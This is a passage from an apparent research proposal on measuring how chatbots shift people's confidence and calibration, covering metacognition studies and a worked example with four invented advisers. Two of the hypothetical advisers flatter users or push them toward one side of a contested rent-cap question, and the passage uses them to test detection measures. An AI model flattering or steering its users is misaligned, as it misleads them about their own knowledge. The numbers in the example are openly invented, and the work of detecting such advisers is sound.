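People's confidence is partly consistent across tasks. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) gave 181 students 40 questions in each of four tasks: remembering word pairs, general knowledge, comparing numbers of dots, and mentally manipulating letters and numbers. Students who were more confident than others on one task tended to be more confident on the rest, with correlations of 0.19 to 0.39 between tasks.

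Calibration also involves being more confident when right than when wrong. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity, or metacognitive efficiency when they correct it for how good the person is at the task. Using a statistical model that pools information across participants, Mazancieux and colleagues estimated correlations in efficiency of 0.28 to 0.69 between tasks, so one task accounted for 7% to 48% of the differences between people on another. When they scored each person separately, the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.25, probably because 40 questions give a noisy score. *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population* compared two tasks in 473 people and found a correlation of 0.52 for overall confidence but 0.09 for efficiency, though noisier measurement may again explain part of the gap.

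Stable confidence can even guarantee poor calibration somewhere, if accuracy changes. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, 59 people answered ten general knowledge questions and three reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. They got about the same share right on both, but they underestimated their score by 7 percentage points on general knowledge and overestimated it by 18 on the reasoning problems. A researcher who used the general knowledge result to correct their confidence on the reasoning problems would have raised it when it was already too high.

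Fischer and Fleming (2024), in *Why metacognition matters in politically contested domains*, review evidence that people know fairly well what they do and don't know about neutral science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, but have much less insight into their knowledge of climate change, which is politically contested. *The accuracy of German citizens' confidence in their climate change knowledge* (2019) reports that people's confidence was only about half as accurate as their knowledge would have allowed. It was less accurate than a separate national sample's confidence about general science and scientists' confidence about the climate. Fischer and Fleming think the most likely reason is that people doubt things they have right, more than that they are sure of things they have wrong.

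This counts against using a general quiz as the bridge and supports using checkable claims from inside the dispute instead. The climate questions were true-or-false statements about a contested subject, and they revealed a weakness that general science questions missed. *Importance of domain-specific metacognition for explaining beliefs about politicized science* similarly found that, among 588 Germans, confidence in climate knowledge predicted beliefs about climate change better than confidence in knowledge of biology and physics did.

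Some evidence, however, suggests that insight into one's own performance has a general component. *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs* found in two samples that people with radical political views had slightly less insight into their performance on a simple visual task. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* reviews studies linking poor insight on such tasks to dogmatism. But Fischer and Fleming note that effects in this field tend to be small. The links can also depend on the topic. In *Contested science*, people with less insight into their reading of the evidence were four times as likely to have views that polarised over climate change, but there was no such relationship for nanotechnology, which is less disputed.

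All of these studies compare people with one another, but the rent study needs a change in calibration on one set of claims to come with a similar change on another. The nearest evidence is from training. Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, asked 54 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates for ranges they were 80% sure contained the right figure. Before training, the trained group's ranges contained it 42% of the time. After feedback on general knowledge questions, this rose to 59% on new general knowledge questions but was only 50% on petroleum engineering questions, where the trained group did no better than the untrained one. Babadimas and colleagues suggest that participants failed to see that the lesson applied. They also describe a 1980 experiment in which training carried over to similar tasks but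 not to dissimilar ones.

Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice report a more hopeful result in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*. In their study, 153 business students made 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks, and less than half an hour of generic training modestly improved both calibration and Brier scores. The researchers call this a proof of concept. Forecasting skill may transfer between tasks better than calibration does. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), the correlation between performance on cognitive tests and later forecasting performance was 0.71 in absolute value, but people can forecast well because they know more or reason better, without being better at judging their own reliability.

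I take from this that the bridge is fairly safe for comparing chatbots on closely related claims, but unsafe for stating how overconfident anyone is about the cap itself. The study can also test part of the assumption by checking whether a chatbot that makes people more overconfident about building permits does the same for their forecasts. If the effect doesn't carry over even between these two, there would be little reason to extend it to whether the cap is fair.

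### Four invented advisers

A worked example shows how the measures behave together. The advisers and all the numbers are invented, as an illustration and not as data.

Residents judge many claims, half of which are true. The claims are worded so that "true" always favours the cap. On each claim, a resident is 70% sure of her answer and has a 70% chance of being right, independently of other residents. Every adviser gives a probability, and residents adopt it.

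The informing adviser uses Bayes' rule to combine the resident's view with its own evidence, which is right 75% of the time. It gives her side 87.5% when the evidence supports her side and about 44% when it doesn't. The flattering adviser always gives her side 75%. The partisan adviser pushes everyone 25 points toward the cap, so residents at 70% go to 95% and those at 30% go to 55%. The doubting adviser always gives her side 65%.

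| Measure | Informing | Flattering | Partisan | Doubting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence in the side favoured (70% before) | Up to 75% | Up to 75% | Up to 75% | Down to 65% |
| Weight of advice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Martingale Score | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Peer score (0.210 before, lower is better) | 0.164 | 0.213 | 0.273 | 0.213 |
| AOT score | No change | Up | No change | Up |

The peer score here uses the surrogate rule, with peers from the no-chat group. The AOT row is a guess, not a calculation, based on the assumption that both praise and repeated calls for doubt raise people's ratings of their own open-mindedness.

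Weight of advice doesn't distinguish between any of the four advisers, and mean confidence distinguishes only the doubting adviser from the rest. AOT doesn't separate the flattering adviser from the doubting one, and it rates both above the informing adviser. The peer score doesn't distinguish flattery from doubt either, because it penalizes being five points too sure as much as being five points too hesitant. The Martingale Score is zero, the best possible score, for both the informing and partisan advisers.

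The Martingale Score and the peer score together are enough to tell the advisers apart. Only the informing adviser has a Martingale Score of zero and an improved peer score. The partisan adviser also has a Martingale Score of zero, but with a much worse peer score. The sign of the Martingale Score then distinguishes flattery from doubt.

This depends on the peers. If they had all talked to the partisan adviser before the study began, they would answer "true" to every claim, and the method would treat "true" as correct every time. The partisan adviser would then appear to improve its users' scores from 0.29 to 0.10, while the informing adviser would appear to worsen them from 0.29 to 0.34. The two advisers are identical on the other four measures, so no combination of those four could reveal the mistake.

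It also depends on how well calibrated residents are at the start. If they had been right about only 60% of the claims they held with 70% confidence, the informing adviser's Martingale Score would have been −0.11, negative like the doubting adviser's. The doubting adviser would have improved the average Brier score from 0.250 to 0.243.

Claims with known answers clear up most of this, since they don't need peers.

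| Claims with known answers | Informing | Flattering | Partisan | Doubting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 75% | 75% | 75% | 65% |
| Share right | 75% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 5 points | 25 points | −5 points |

An adviser could inform people accurately about building permits and still push them toward thinking the cap is fair. Its users would be well calibrated on the claims that can be checked. On the contested claims they would all shift toward the cap, but so would people who had heard good evidence for it. The assigned-side group can partly separate these two explanations. If its members move 25 points toward whichever side the chatbot was randomly assigned to argue, a 25-point shift after talking to any other chatbot is weak evidence that the arguments were good. If they move 25 points when the chatbot argues for the cap and only five when it argues against,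 the case for the cap is at least more persuasive to these residents, as this chatbot presents it.
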